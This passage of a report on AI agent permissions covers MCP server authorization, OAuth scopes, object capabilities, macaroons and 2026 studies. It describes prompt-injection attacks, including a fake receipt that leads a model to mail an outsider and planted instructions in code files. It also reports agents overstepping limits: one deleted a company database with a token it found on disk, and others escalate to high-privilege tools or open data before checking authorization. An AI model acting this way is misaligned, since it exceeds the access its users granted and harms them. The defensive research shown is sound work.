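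The user has to trust the server with everything the Gmail token allows. The server's operator could read all the mail. Someone who breaks into the server could steal all its users' tokens, as probably happened at Context AI. The operator can also change what a tool does after the user has approved it.

An honest developer can also get the limit wrong. *MAP* (2026) describes a server that should only read a database to produce reports, but whose database password also allows changes to the data. The agent's input influences the commands the server sends to the database. If the server's code doesn't adequately restrict those commands, the agent can cause a change the developer never meant to allow, and the database will accept it.

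A server in this position can also become a confused deputy and act for an attacker. The security guide describes an attack on servers that present themselves to an outside service under one fixed identity, whichever assistant is calling:

1. The user connects an assistant, and the outside service remembers that the user has approved the MCP server.
2. An attacker registers a fake assistant with the MCP server and sends the user a link that starts a new login.
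3. The outside service recognizes the MCP server and skips its consent screen.
4. The MCP server sends the login code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can then use the victim's account through the server.

To prevent this, the server must show its own consent page for each new assistant before contacting the outside service. The user still depends on the developer to implement this step.

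Limiting an agent's access at the server is therefore most useful when the user already trusts the server's operator with the whole account. This is the case for a server run by the mail provider, or for one on the user's own computer if its code is sound. A server from an unfamiliar company protects the user from the agent but gives that company access to the entire mailbox.

### What deployed servers do

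Zhou and colleagues searched the internet for remote MCP servers and confirmed 7,973 live ones by connecting to them.

| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers that the researchers examined more closely were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database. It let anyone on the internet query more than 5,000 records, including names, addresses and phone numbers.

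The researchers could fully test 119 of the servers that used OAuth. Of these, 81 also connected to another service on the user's behalf, so the two-token arrangement is common. All 119 had at least one security flaw. The other OAuth servers may have fewer flaws, because the researchers could test only servers that let a new assistant register automatically, and automatic registration was the most common source of flaws.

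In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) found that 91.8% of the 414 servers audited lacked OAuth in July 2026, compared with about 70% in Zhou and colleagues' larger sample. The two samples came from different sources, and servers without OAuth aren't always unprotected, since some use fixed keys. Padilla also counted 687 tools that could run commands on the server's computer without any access control, which is about as broad as a permission can be.

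These figures mostly describe who can call a server. They don't show how much of a user's Gmail or bank account the server can reach with its own tokens.

### Permissions that outlast their use

An agent that collects scopes as it goes can make only permitted calls and still end up with far more authority than its current step needs. In *CreepScope*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this excess by counting the permissions the agent could use but doesn't need at each step, and adding up the counts. If *A*ₜ is the set available at step *t* and *P*ₜ is the set that step needs, the score is the sum of |*A*ₜ \ *P*ₜ| over all steps.

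Suppose an agent reads a file, changes a setting and then sends a message. If it gets all three permissions at the start, it holds two permissions it doesn't need at each of the three steps, for a score of 6. If it gets each permission when it first needs it and keeps it, the score is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission expires after its step, the score is 0.

Yu and colleagues applied this measure to 12 tasks of four to seven steps, involving storage, communication and cloud services. The table shows averages per task.

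| How the agent gets permissions | Total score | Part of the score from permissions it has finished with | Permissions left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in that type of service, from the start | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| Everything the task needs, from the start | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Each permission when first needed, then kept | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Each permission for one step only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

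MCP's rule for requesting more scopes works like the third row. Requesting permissions late halves the excess compared with granting all the task's permissions at the start, but just as many permissions remain in place afterward.

The researchers wrote the tasks themselves and decided which permission each step needed, so these numbers follow from the design and don't show how common the problem is. They also ran a small test with a real model, Qwen2 7B, on a simulated mail task. The agent had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. After it sent the reply, a fake delivery receipt told it to send a second message to an outsider. The model tried to do so in all 12 runs with the fake receipt. The second message went out in the nine runs where the agent still had permission to send, but not in the three where that permission had expired. The agent completed the user's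 task every time.

The test used one old, small model on one task, and newer models might ignore the receipt. A real system would also have to work out what each step needs, which the researchers supplied in the test. Expiry wouldn't help if the hidden text arrived before the agent had sent the legitimate reply, unless the permission also specified the recipient. Still, the test shows that MCP's growing grants create a risk, which removing permissions after use would reduce.

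### One request for the whole task

In *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, Huawei engineers Jia and Peng (2026) instead propose that an agent plan its task first and then ask for all the scopes together. Their August 2026 draft is a submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, and has no official standing yet.

MCP currently has no standard way for a server to list the scopes each tool needs, so an agent often detects a missing scope only when the server rejects a call. Under the proposal, each tool's description would include its scopes. An agent that must read a document, update it and add a calendar event would combine `drive.read`, `drive.write` and `calendar.write` into one list. If the service treats write access as including read access, the agent would request only the last two. The user would see one consent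 screen for each authorization server involved, and the agent would be less likely to stop halfway for lack of a permission.

The drawback is that the agent holds every permission from the first step to the last, as in the second row of the CreepScope table. Jia and Peng acknowledge this and warn of "blind signing", in which a user approves a long list without understanding it. They recommend that the agent exchange its token for a weaker one after each step and cancel it at the end. That would remove most of the leftover authority if agents and authorization servers did it. The proposal also assumes that the agent can predict its steps. An agent that discovers halfway through that it needs another tool would still have to ask again.

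### How people answer permission prompts

Asking for permissions in stages protects users only if they consider each request. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from slightly different prompts, in which an assistant asks the user to approve a single action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding assistant accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These high rates don't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent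 with people tiring of reading the prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had less to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. But real users start a quarter of interactive sessions with the prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had given too little information. A user who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, approves whatever code is in that file.

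*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. An "always allow" button turns an approval given for those reasons into a lasting permission. Experienced users seem to compensate somewhat. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), they approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often.

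Better prompts help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction gets the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the final request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

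| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

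Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organizing it could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the simplest one. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions, so they had little time to get tired.

Neither experiment compared asking for scopes one by one with asking for them all at once. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its assistant proposes, compared with 3% of individual actions. People may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with. A few well-explained requests probably work better than a long series of small ones. An OAuth consent screen that adds `drafts:write` halfway through a task explains little, because it shows the kind of access but not what the agent is about to do with it.

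### The six questions

The task is to use an MCP server to draft replies to this week's mail from one accountant. Many of the answers about permissions depend on how the developer wrote the server.

1. Action: yes, if the server has separate tools or scopes for drafting and sending. The server's own Gmail token still allows both.
2. Object: yes, if the server's code returns only the accountant's messages. MCP itself ties a token to one server, but not to a sender or folder.
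3. Arguments: possible. A server can check the details of a call and demand a different scope for different details, but MCP has no standard way for a user to set such limits.
4. Duration and number of uses: partly. Authorization servers should issue short-lived tokens, but an assistant can also get a refresh token. MCP has no limit on the number of calls.
5. Conditions: only those that the developer programs into the server.
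6. Narrowing and passing on: partly. A server can put narrow tools in front of a broad token. MCP's own procedure for changing scopes only adds them, and an agent has no standard way to make a weaker token for a helper.

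## Object capabilities: permissions that can be narrowed and passed on

An agent that delegates a task to a helper often has to share its own token, because the holder of an ordinary OAuth token can't turn it into a weaker one. Object capabilities, an older approach to access control, make it easy to pass on narrower permissions. An object capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and grants the right to use it. A program that holds one can wrap it in a more limited version and pass that on without asking an administrator.

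### Names and references

*Early Capability Architectures* traces the word "capability" to 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn of MIT designed a hypothetical operating system for computers that ran several people's programs at once. Each computation had a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specified what the computation could do with it, for example read or write.

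Most systems instead attach a list of permitted users, called an access control list, to each object. When a program asks for a file by name, the operating system checks which user is running the program. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares this to a world where doors have no keys and open by themselves for the right people. The paper calls it ambient authority, because a program uses its permissions without specifying which ones.

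Programs with ambient authority can do far more than they need to. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, give the example of Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, respond to clicks and perhaps save a game. On an ordinary computer it can also read the user's email. They illustrate the alternative with two Unix commands that both copy a file:

```
cp report.txt copy.txt
cat < report.txt > copy.txt
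```

The `cp` program receives two file names, so it needs access to every file the user might name. In the second line, the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat` already open. Unix still lets `cat` reach the user's other files, but `cat` doesn't need them for this job. Google Drive's file picker works like the second command.

### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. As Hardy explained in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988, it happened like this:

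1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX.
2. Users could tell the compiler where to put debugging output by typing the name of a file.
3. Tymshare's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A user typed that name.
4. The operating system saw that the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX, so it let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

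Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy. It had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission for SYSX, and had no way to specify to the operating system which one to apply.

The obvious fixes don't work well. If the compiler refused to write debugging output to BILL, other sensitive files in SYSX would still be exposed. Refusing every name in SYSX might block users who had a legitimate reason to put output there. Tymshare added a way for a program to switch between its two sources of authority, but some programs needed more than two.

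With capabilities, the compiler would hold a reference to the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging output would supply a reference to the output file. A user who isn't allowed to write to BILL would have no reference to it, so they couldn't make the compiler write to it by typing its name.

An agent that reads mail is in much the same position as the compiler. A stranger's message can name something, such as a file to open, and the agent's broad token gives it the authority to act on that name. If the agent held only references to particular files, the name alone would not let it open anything. The problem returns if one of the agent's references lets it send mail to any address, because the stranger can then supply the address. A safer reference would let the agent reply only to the accountant.

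### Wrappers and forwarders

A program can narrow a capability by putting another object in front of it. In this Python sketch, a main agent can read any message in a mailbox and wants a helper to read only the accountant's:

```python
def only_from(read_message, sender):
    def read(message_id):
        message = read_message(message_id)
        if message.sender != sender:
            raise PermissionError("wrong sender")
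        return message
    return read

def revocable(target):
    active = True
    def forward(argument):
        if not active:
            raise PermissionError("revoked")
        return target(argument)
    def revoke():
        nonlocal active
        active = False
    return forward, revoke

accountant_mail = only_from(read_any_message, "accountant@example.com")
for_helper, stop_helper = revocable(accountant_mail)
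```

The main agent gives `for_helper` to the helper and keeps `stop_helper`. The helper can read the accountant's messages and nothing else. It can also narrow `for_helper` further, perhaps to one week of messages, and pass the result to a third agent. When the main agent calls `stop_helper()`, the helper and the third agent both lose access. Miller and Shapiro trace this method of revocation to Redell, who described it in 1974.

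The method works only if the helper can't get past the wrapper. Ordinary Python doesn't guarantee this, because a program can inspect a function and extract the objects inside it. Miller and Shapiro use E, a language designed for object capabilities, and exclude Java and Smalltalk because objects in those languages can also interact through shared variables. For an agent, it is simpler to run the wrapper as a separate program that accepts only certain requests. An MCP server that returns only the accountant's mail is one example.

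### Macaroons

Every request has to pass through a wrapper, so the wrapper has to keep running for as long as anyone uses it. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) instead puts the restrictions in the token, called a macaroon. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add restrictions to it, but nobody can remove them.

Macaroons use HMAC, a function that takes a key and a text and produces a short code. Without the key, nobody can produce the right code for a text, and the code doesn't reveal the key. If *K* is a secret that only the service knows, *id* is the token's identifier and *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the restrictions, the service and the holders compute a chain of signatures:

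*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ)

Each signature is the key for the next one. The token contains the identifier, the restrictions and only the last signature.

Suppose a mail service supported macaroons, and a main agent held one that allowed it to read, draft and send mail. It wants a helper to summarize the accountant's messages by 18:00 on 7 December 2026, so it adds three restrictions:

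| Step | Restriction added | New signature |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, "mailbox-17") |
| 1 | `operation = read` | *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "operation = read") |
| 2 | `sender = accountant@example.com` | *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "sender = accountant@example.com") |
| 3 | `time < 2026-12-07T18:00Z` | *s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, "time < 2026-12-07T18:00Z") |

The main agent does this without contacting the mail service. It gives the helper the identifier, the three restrictions and *s*₃, but not the earlier signatures. To remove the time limit, the helper would need *s*₂, which it can't work out from *s*₃. It can add a fourth restriction, because that only requires *s*₃. Adding `sender = doctor@example.com` wouldn't let it read the doctor's mail, since every restriction has to hold and no message comes from both senders.

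When the helper asks for a message, the service recomputes the chain from *K* and compares the result with *s*₃. A match shows that nobody has altered the restrictions. The service must then check each restriction against the request, which means looking up the message's sender and the current time. If it doesn't understand a restriction, it has to refuse the request.

Macaroons therefore wouldn't let a Gmail user limit an agent to one sender unless Google wrote code to check senders. But Google wouldn't have to define a scope for every combination of sender, action and time, because users and agents could combine the restrictions themselves.

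A restriction can also require proof from another service. For example, a macaroon might allow an agent to send mail only with a fresh confirmation from an approval app on the user's phone. The app would issue the confirmation as a second macaroon, which might last only a few seconds. The mail service could verify it without any direct relationship with the app's maker.

The main technical drawback of macaroons is that only the issuing service can check them, because checking requires *K*. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that avoids this problem.

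### Chains of agents

In OAuth, programs can pass on authority through token exchange. A program sends its token to the authorization server and asks for a different one, perhaps with fewer scopes, for a helper to use. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for identifying agents, points out that only the authorization server can narrow an OAuth token's scopes, so the main agent can't make a weaker token itself. AWS session policies have the same limitation, although AWS lets the caller write the narrower policy.

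| | OAuth token exchange | Macaroon |
|---|---|---|
| Who narrows the permission | The authorization server, on request | Any holder |
| What the new limits can be | Those the server offers | Those the service can check |
| What stops the new token from being broader | The server's rules | The chain of hashes |
| Record of who passed it on | Optional | None, unless someone adds it |

An agent that holds `gmail.readonly` gains little from token exchange, because Google has no narrower scope for reading the mailbox in the background. Token exchange is more useful when an agent has several scopes and its helper needs only one.

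Sources disagree about whether token exchange records the chain of agents. *AIP* says the new token has no record of the original authorization, while *Provable Authority* (2026) says token exchange can express chains of delegation. The standard has an optional field for the chain, so the chain is recorded only if the authorization server fills it in. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes keeping the whole chain with the permission, so that a policy can depend on who delegated to whom and within what limits.

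The 2026 IETF drafts by Jia and Peng and by Kasselman and colleagues both stay close to OAuth. This approach should work well inside a company where every agent uses the same authorization server. Across companies, each company has to configure its authorization server in advance to accept the others' tokens.

Other proposals for agents use macaroons. *AIP* cites one from Google DeepMind for "Delegation Capability Tokens". In *CAPMAS* (2026), an agent copies its macaroon, adds the sub-task and its limits, and gives the copy to the next agent. Agents can delegate without contacting a server. But a service that receives a macaroon sends it to a central identity system for checking, so CAPMAS depends on that system being available.

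*Stateful Least Privilege Authorization for the Cloud* (Cao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a more flexible restriction. An app's developer attaches a small program to an OAuth-like token, and the service runs the program to decide whether to allow each request. The program can check a log of what the app has already done. A token could therefore allow an agent to send only one message, which neither Gmail's scopes nor AWS's policies can do. But the service has to agree to run programs written by outsiders, which would be a big step for a mail provider that doesn't yet offer a limit by sender.

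### Different permissions for each helper

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) tested narrowing on coding agents. In its example, a developer asks the main agent to fix failing tests, and the main agent sends one helper to run the tests and another to edit the code. An attacker has planted a fake notice in the test output that a signing key has changed, with an instruction to put the new key, which belongs to the attacker, in a source file.

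A single policy for the whole task can't prevent this, because the task requires permission to edit source files. Their system, CapScope, gives that permission only to the helper that edits the code. It works in four steps:

1. A language model sees the developer's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary code turns the prediction into a maximum set of permissions and freezes it.
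3. When the main agent delegates a job, it proposes permissions for the helper. The code removes any that exceed the maximum.
4. The code checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

The experiment paired five small Python repair tasks with malicious instructions planted in five kinds of places, such as a README file or a code comment. Each combination ran three times under each of four arrangements, for 300 runs in total.

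| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the whole task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The model still tried to carry out the planted instruction in 34 of the CapScope runs, so most of the protection came from the checks rather than the model's own behavior. The three successful attacks all came from AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that the main agent normally reads. Bouras and colleagues explain that planted text can influence which permissions the main agent requests for a helper, and CapScope grants any that are within the maximum.

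CapScope more than doubled the average time, partly because agents kept retrying calls it had blocked. In two of the seven failed repairs, the initial prediction left out permission to edit the source code. Larger jobs would probably make that prediction harder. The study also used only one model, Qwen3.5-flash.

CapScope uses the vocabulary of object capabilities, but Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't an object-capability system. The agent names a file, and the surrounding software looks up whether that agent may use it. One advantage over giving the agent tokens is that the agent holds nothing it could leak.

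### When a "capability" is only a tool

Some papers use "capability" for any tool that an agent can call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) uses "capability gating" to mean deciding which tools appear in an agent's menu. A refund tool is a capability in this sense even if it can refund any amount to any account. The word has misled people before. Miller and colleagues note that one "POSIX capability", a permission flag in some operating systems, lets a program change the owner of any file on the computer.

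Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of software for building agents: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but by default none checks the details of each call, such as the amount or the destination account, against a policy before running the tool. Developers can add such a check, and Stripe's remote servers, which the audit didn't cover, may have their own.

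In a demonstration on a mock payment system, LangChain executed an agent's call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic's own tool, ScopeGate, blocked the same call because the account wasn't on a list the operator had approved. ScopeGate also limits amounts, requires protection against duplicate payments, and refuses calls to any tool that isn't in its policy.

In small tests by its own author, ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks and allowed all 10 legitimate calls. It also blocked all 29 unauthorized attempts by an AI attacker that could read the reasons for earlier refusals. The tests were still hard enough to expose a bug in an earlier version, which accepted "not a number" as a payment amount because that value isn't greater than the limit.

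ScopeGate checks a policy, as Progent does. A developer using object capabilities would instead replace the general refund tool with one that can refund only this customer, up to a fixed amount. Either method would have stopped the demonstration attack, but the developer has to write the policy or build the narrower tool.

### Objections to capabilities

Security researchers have argued about capabilities for decades. Miller (2003), in *Notice of New Thread*, reports that the USENIX Security conference rejected the paper *Capability Myths Demolished*. Frantz (2015), in a mailing-list thread named after the paper, *Capability Myths Demolished*, quotes and answers a critic who complained that the paper meets objections by adding extensions to the capability model. That criticism seems unfair on revocation, where the paper's reply uses a technique from 1974, but the paper's replies apply better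 to objects inside one system than to tokens on the web.

**Revocation.** The giver of a capability can revoke it by handing over a forwarding object and later switching it off, as in the Python example, but only if they set up the forwarder beforehand. This answers critics who said that capabilities can't be taken back, though Miller and colleagues concede that the objection holds when capabilities are like keys that people can copy, as most web tokens are. A service can still cancel a token by keeping a list of revoked ones, or make tokens expire quickly. Birgisson and colleagues suggest macaroons that last only seconds.

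**Uncontrolled sharing.** Another complaint was that a program could pass its capabilities to anyone. In an object-capability system, a program can pass a capability only to an object it already has a reference to, so a program with no reference to the outside world can't share anything with it. This protection depends on the system keeping capabilities separate from ordinary data, and a web token is ordinary data. An agent that can see its own token and send email can email the token, so the objection still applies to agents unless other software hides the token from the model.

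*Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, a post from the hosting company Fly.io, says a stolen token is usually "game over". It suggests narrowing a token just before using it, so that a banking app would send a token that allows only one kind of request. Someone who intercepts that token can do little with it, but someone who breaks into the app's storage may still find the broad original. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) discusses ways of binding a token to a cryptographic key, so that a thief would need the key too. Neither measure helps if an attacker persuades the agent to misuse its own token.

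**Audit.** After a break-in, a security officer wants a list of everyone who had access to the stolen data. Forwarders hide some of them, because the list includes the forwarder but not the helper behind it. Miller and Shapiro reply that a list of permissions was never complete, since anyone who can read a file can also send copies of it. That is true, but it doesn't give the officer a better list. Macaroons make the problem worse, because holders can pass them on without telling the service. A company could log every delegation, but that would make delegation somewhat less convenient. This seems to be the technical objection with the weakest reply.

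Low adoption is the most serious objection for someone choosing permissions for an agent today. Birgisson and colleagues designed macaroons to be easy to adopt, but Gmail, Microsoft Graph and Railway still don't let a token's holder add restrictions to it. In slides on macaroons, Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them, and calls the most common software library quirky and not widely liked.

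### Misusing a few permissions

Even an agent with very few references can use them for the wrong purpose. Miller and colleagues explain that a program avoids becoming a confused deputy only if it remembers what each reference is for. They warn against trying every reference until one works. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did something similar when it used a token it had found in an unrelated file.

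Permissions can also be dangerous in combination. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent preparing a summary for executives. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarizes both and emails the result to a mailing list. The agent is allowed to take each of these steps, but together they send salary data to people who shouldn't see it.

Their system, ChainCaps, attaches limits to the data as well as to the agent. Every piece of data has a "budget", which is the set of places it may still go. If a tool *t* combines inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the output's budget is

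*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)

where Pass(*t*) is the most that the tool's own rules allow. Suppose the user may view the salaries but nobody may email them, while the web figures may go anywhere. The summary then has the salaries' budget, so ChainCaps shows it to the user and blocks the email. As with a macaroon, each step can only keep or reduce what is allowed. An operator can approve an exception with a signed, single-use token.

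Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary ones, running each task three times. Between 25% and 68% of attacks succeeded without ChainCaps, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 4.8% with it. Agents using ChainCaps still completed 96% to 100% of the ordinary tasks. Most of the attacks that succeeded despite ChainCaps used scripts or terminal commands to move data where it couldn't be tracked.

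These results depend on someone correctly describing where each kind of data may go and what each tool does. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack when experts wrote the descriptions. When the descriptions were careless, it blocked only 27.3% of attacks, and the agents completed only half of the ordinary tasks.

ChainCaps also can't detect which parts of a model's input influenced its output. Once the model has read the salaries, the limits on them apply to everything it writes afterward, even a note about lunch. ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of the tasks in a set of difficult but legitimate ones. Resetting the limits between tasks reduced this to 20%.

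An agent may also gain new permissions from a call it was allowed to make. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) imagine an agent that is allowed to spend 20 dollars on a server with read-only access. The price and the order are correct, but the provider returns an administrator's credential. They propose holding back anything a provider returns until software has checked what it allows.

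None of these systems can check whether a permitted action is a good idea. An agent whose only permission is to save replies to the accountant can still save one that agrees to the wrong tax figure.

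## Asking the agent to limit itself

Gmail can't limit an agent to the user's emails with an accountant, but the user can tell the agent to read only those. Companies do the same when they give an agent a broad access token and list the tools or data it may use, either in a prompt or in a rules file that the agent reads at startup. The service doesn't receive these instructions, so it carries out any call the token covers.

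Asking an agent to limit itself can work only if the model can recognize what a task needs, stay within a stated limit, and resist written arguments for more access. In tests from 2026, models were much better at following a stated limit than at working one out for themselves.

### Recognizing what a task needs

In Xu's multiple-choice experiments, models nearly always picked a minimal grant from a list. Writing one from scratch is harder. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write rules for which files an agent could read, change or run in 120 realistic terminal tasks. Leading models often left out permissions that the task required and also granted ones it didn't use, including access to sensitive files. More reasoning only made each model err more consistently in one direction, either towards broad rules that exposed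 too much or towards tight rules that broke the task.

Models wrote better permission rules when the job was split into two steps. The model first simulated the task and listed everything it might need, then reviewed each entry and removed what it couldn't justify. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to be too strict, and made attacks less successful against every model tested. The tasks involved only files, so the results don't show how well a model would write rules for mail or payments.

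Most agents never write such rules and just start calling tools. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures how far they go beyond the request, using 720 requests in eight areas, including banking and healthcare, with six tools in each. The request "check my balance" needs one call, but a banking agent may also fetch the transaction history and card details. All seven models tested used more tools than necessary, from 1.18 to 2.39 times as many, or about 0.7 extra calls per request. The models used 2.7 times as many tools as they needed when requests were vague, but almost no extra tools when the same requests were worded precisely.

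Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing the costs of two mistakes. Suppose a call has probability *p* of being necessary, leaving out a necessary call costs *m*, and making an unnecessary one costs *e*. The agent does best to make the call when

*p* > *e* / (*e* + *m*)

An agent that treats missing a needed call as nine times as bad as making an unnecessary one will make any call with more than a 10% chance of being needed. A vague request puts more calls above that threshold. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't test whether models weigh the two errors this way.

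The experiment counted a call as necessary only if the user's literal words required it, which is a strict standard. When people reviewed 340 of the extra calls, they judged 71.2% unwanted, 11.8% wanted and the rest neutral. The wanted share was 15.6% for vague requests, so some of the extra calls were useful. The tools were simulated, and none of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The experiment shows a widespread tendency to make extra calls, but it doesn't measure how much private data deployed agents read.

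As in the file experiment, a review step reduced the excess. Asking models only to justify each planned call increased the unnecessary personal data they accessed by 9%, apparently because they treated a stated reason as permission. Asking them to delete unjustified calls reduced it by 36%. Doing both reduced it by 43%, but also lowered the share of necessary calls the agents made from 94% to 89%.

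Sometimes an agent has to look something up before it can tell what it may read. In an example from *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026), an employee asks an agent to pay a new recipient, and company policy lets the agent open the recipient's bank details only if someone has verified the recipient. Some agents open the policy and the bank details together. They then discover that verification failed and correctly refuse to pay, but they have already read bank details they weren't allowed to open.

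Zhao and Lin ran each task in two versions, one authorized and one not. The best of 11 model configurations, which included versions of GPT 6.2 and Gemini 4, handled both versions correctly 59.8% of the time. Premature reading accounted for 78.3% of the violations. Zhao and Lin had used earlier model runs to select hard tasks, so ordinary office work would probably produce fewer failures. They also wrote a separate set of tasks before running any model on it. On the 12 of these that restricted reading, four models succeeded between 30.6% and 86.1% of the time. All four reached at least 97.2% when the prompt named the checks to perform without giving their results, so the models could apply the rule but often failed to look for it.

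### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database ran into a credential problem and used a more powerful token it had found on disk. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether milder obstacles also lead agents to use more powerful tools. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios offered six tools that could all do the job, three ordinary ones and three with more authority than necessary. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent could submit a standard personnel form or overwrite the company's directories with master credentials. The ordinary tools could return temporary errors, such as a lost connection.

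Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios when there was still an ordinary one they hadn't tried. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and under 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

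Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably stop it from using excessive privilege. It cut one Qwen model's score for harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of excessive privilege rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training directly for least privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's use of excessive privilege to 27.0%.

Agents may choose badly because nobody has told them how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 scenarios on eight models with labels such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10" on each tool. They also tried an instruction to use the fewest permissions possible and to retry a failed tool before choosing a stronger one. In their version, an ordinary tool always failed on the first call and worked on the second. These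 are the results for two of the models:

| What the model received | Qwen3.5-397B: used a high-privilege tool too early | Qwen3.5-397B: finished without one | GPT-5.2: used one too early | GPT-5.2: finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 38.4% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 50.9% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 21.5% | 2.4% | 52.4% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% | 1.5% | 68.9% |
| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 65.8% |

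"Too early" means before the agent had tried all three ordinary tools. On most models, the labels mainly delayed the choice of a high-privilege tool, though they look very effective by this measure. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B with only the labels tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then used a high-privilege tool. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked. Labels showing response times instead of privilege didn't help any model, so the improvement came from the information about privilege.

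Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never escalated, but without help it finished only 19.9% of the scenarios, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the errors. A user may want that during a real outage, when a retry might not work. The scenarios measure which tools an agent prefers among those it already has. A company could reduce use of the three powerful tools to zero on every model by withholding them, and Parkinson and colleagues themselves describe labels as a complement to enforcement.

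### Staying within a stated limit

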